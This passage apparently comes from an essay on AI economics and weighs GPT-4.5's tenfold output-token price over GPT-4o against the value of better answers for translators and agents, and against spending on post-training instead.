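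The remaining possibility is that skills improve too little to justify the higher price, and GPT-4.5 came closest to this. By Lockwood's figures, it cost $150 per million output tokens, ten times as much as GPT-4o, so a 2,000-token reply cost 30 cents instead of 3. If the better reply saves a translator 12 percent of a half-hour task at $30 an hour, it is worth $1.80, which is more than the extra 27 cents. An agent that writes a million tokens costs $135 more with GPT-4.5, and a 12 percent saving would cover that only on a job worth over $1,100.

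Whether a fall in pretraining loss is worth paying for also depends on what else the money could buy. In 2025, OpenAI got more from post-training a smaller model than from making GPT-4.5 cheaper or better. The same fall in loss could become worth paying for again if reinforcement learning becomes as expensive as Ord expects, or if customers need models that answer well with less thinking.
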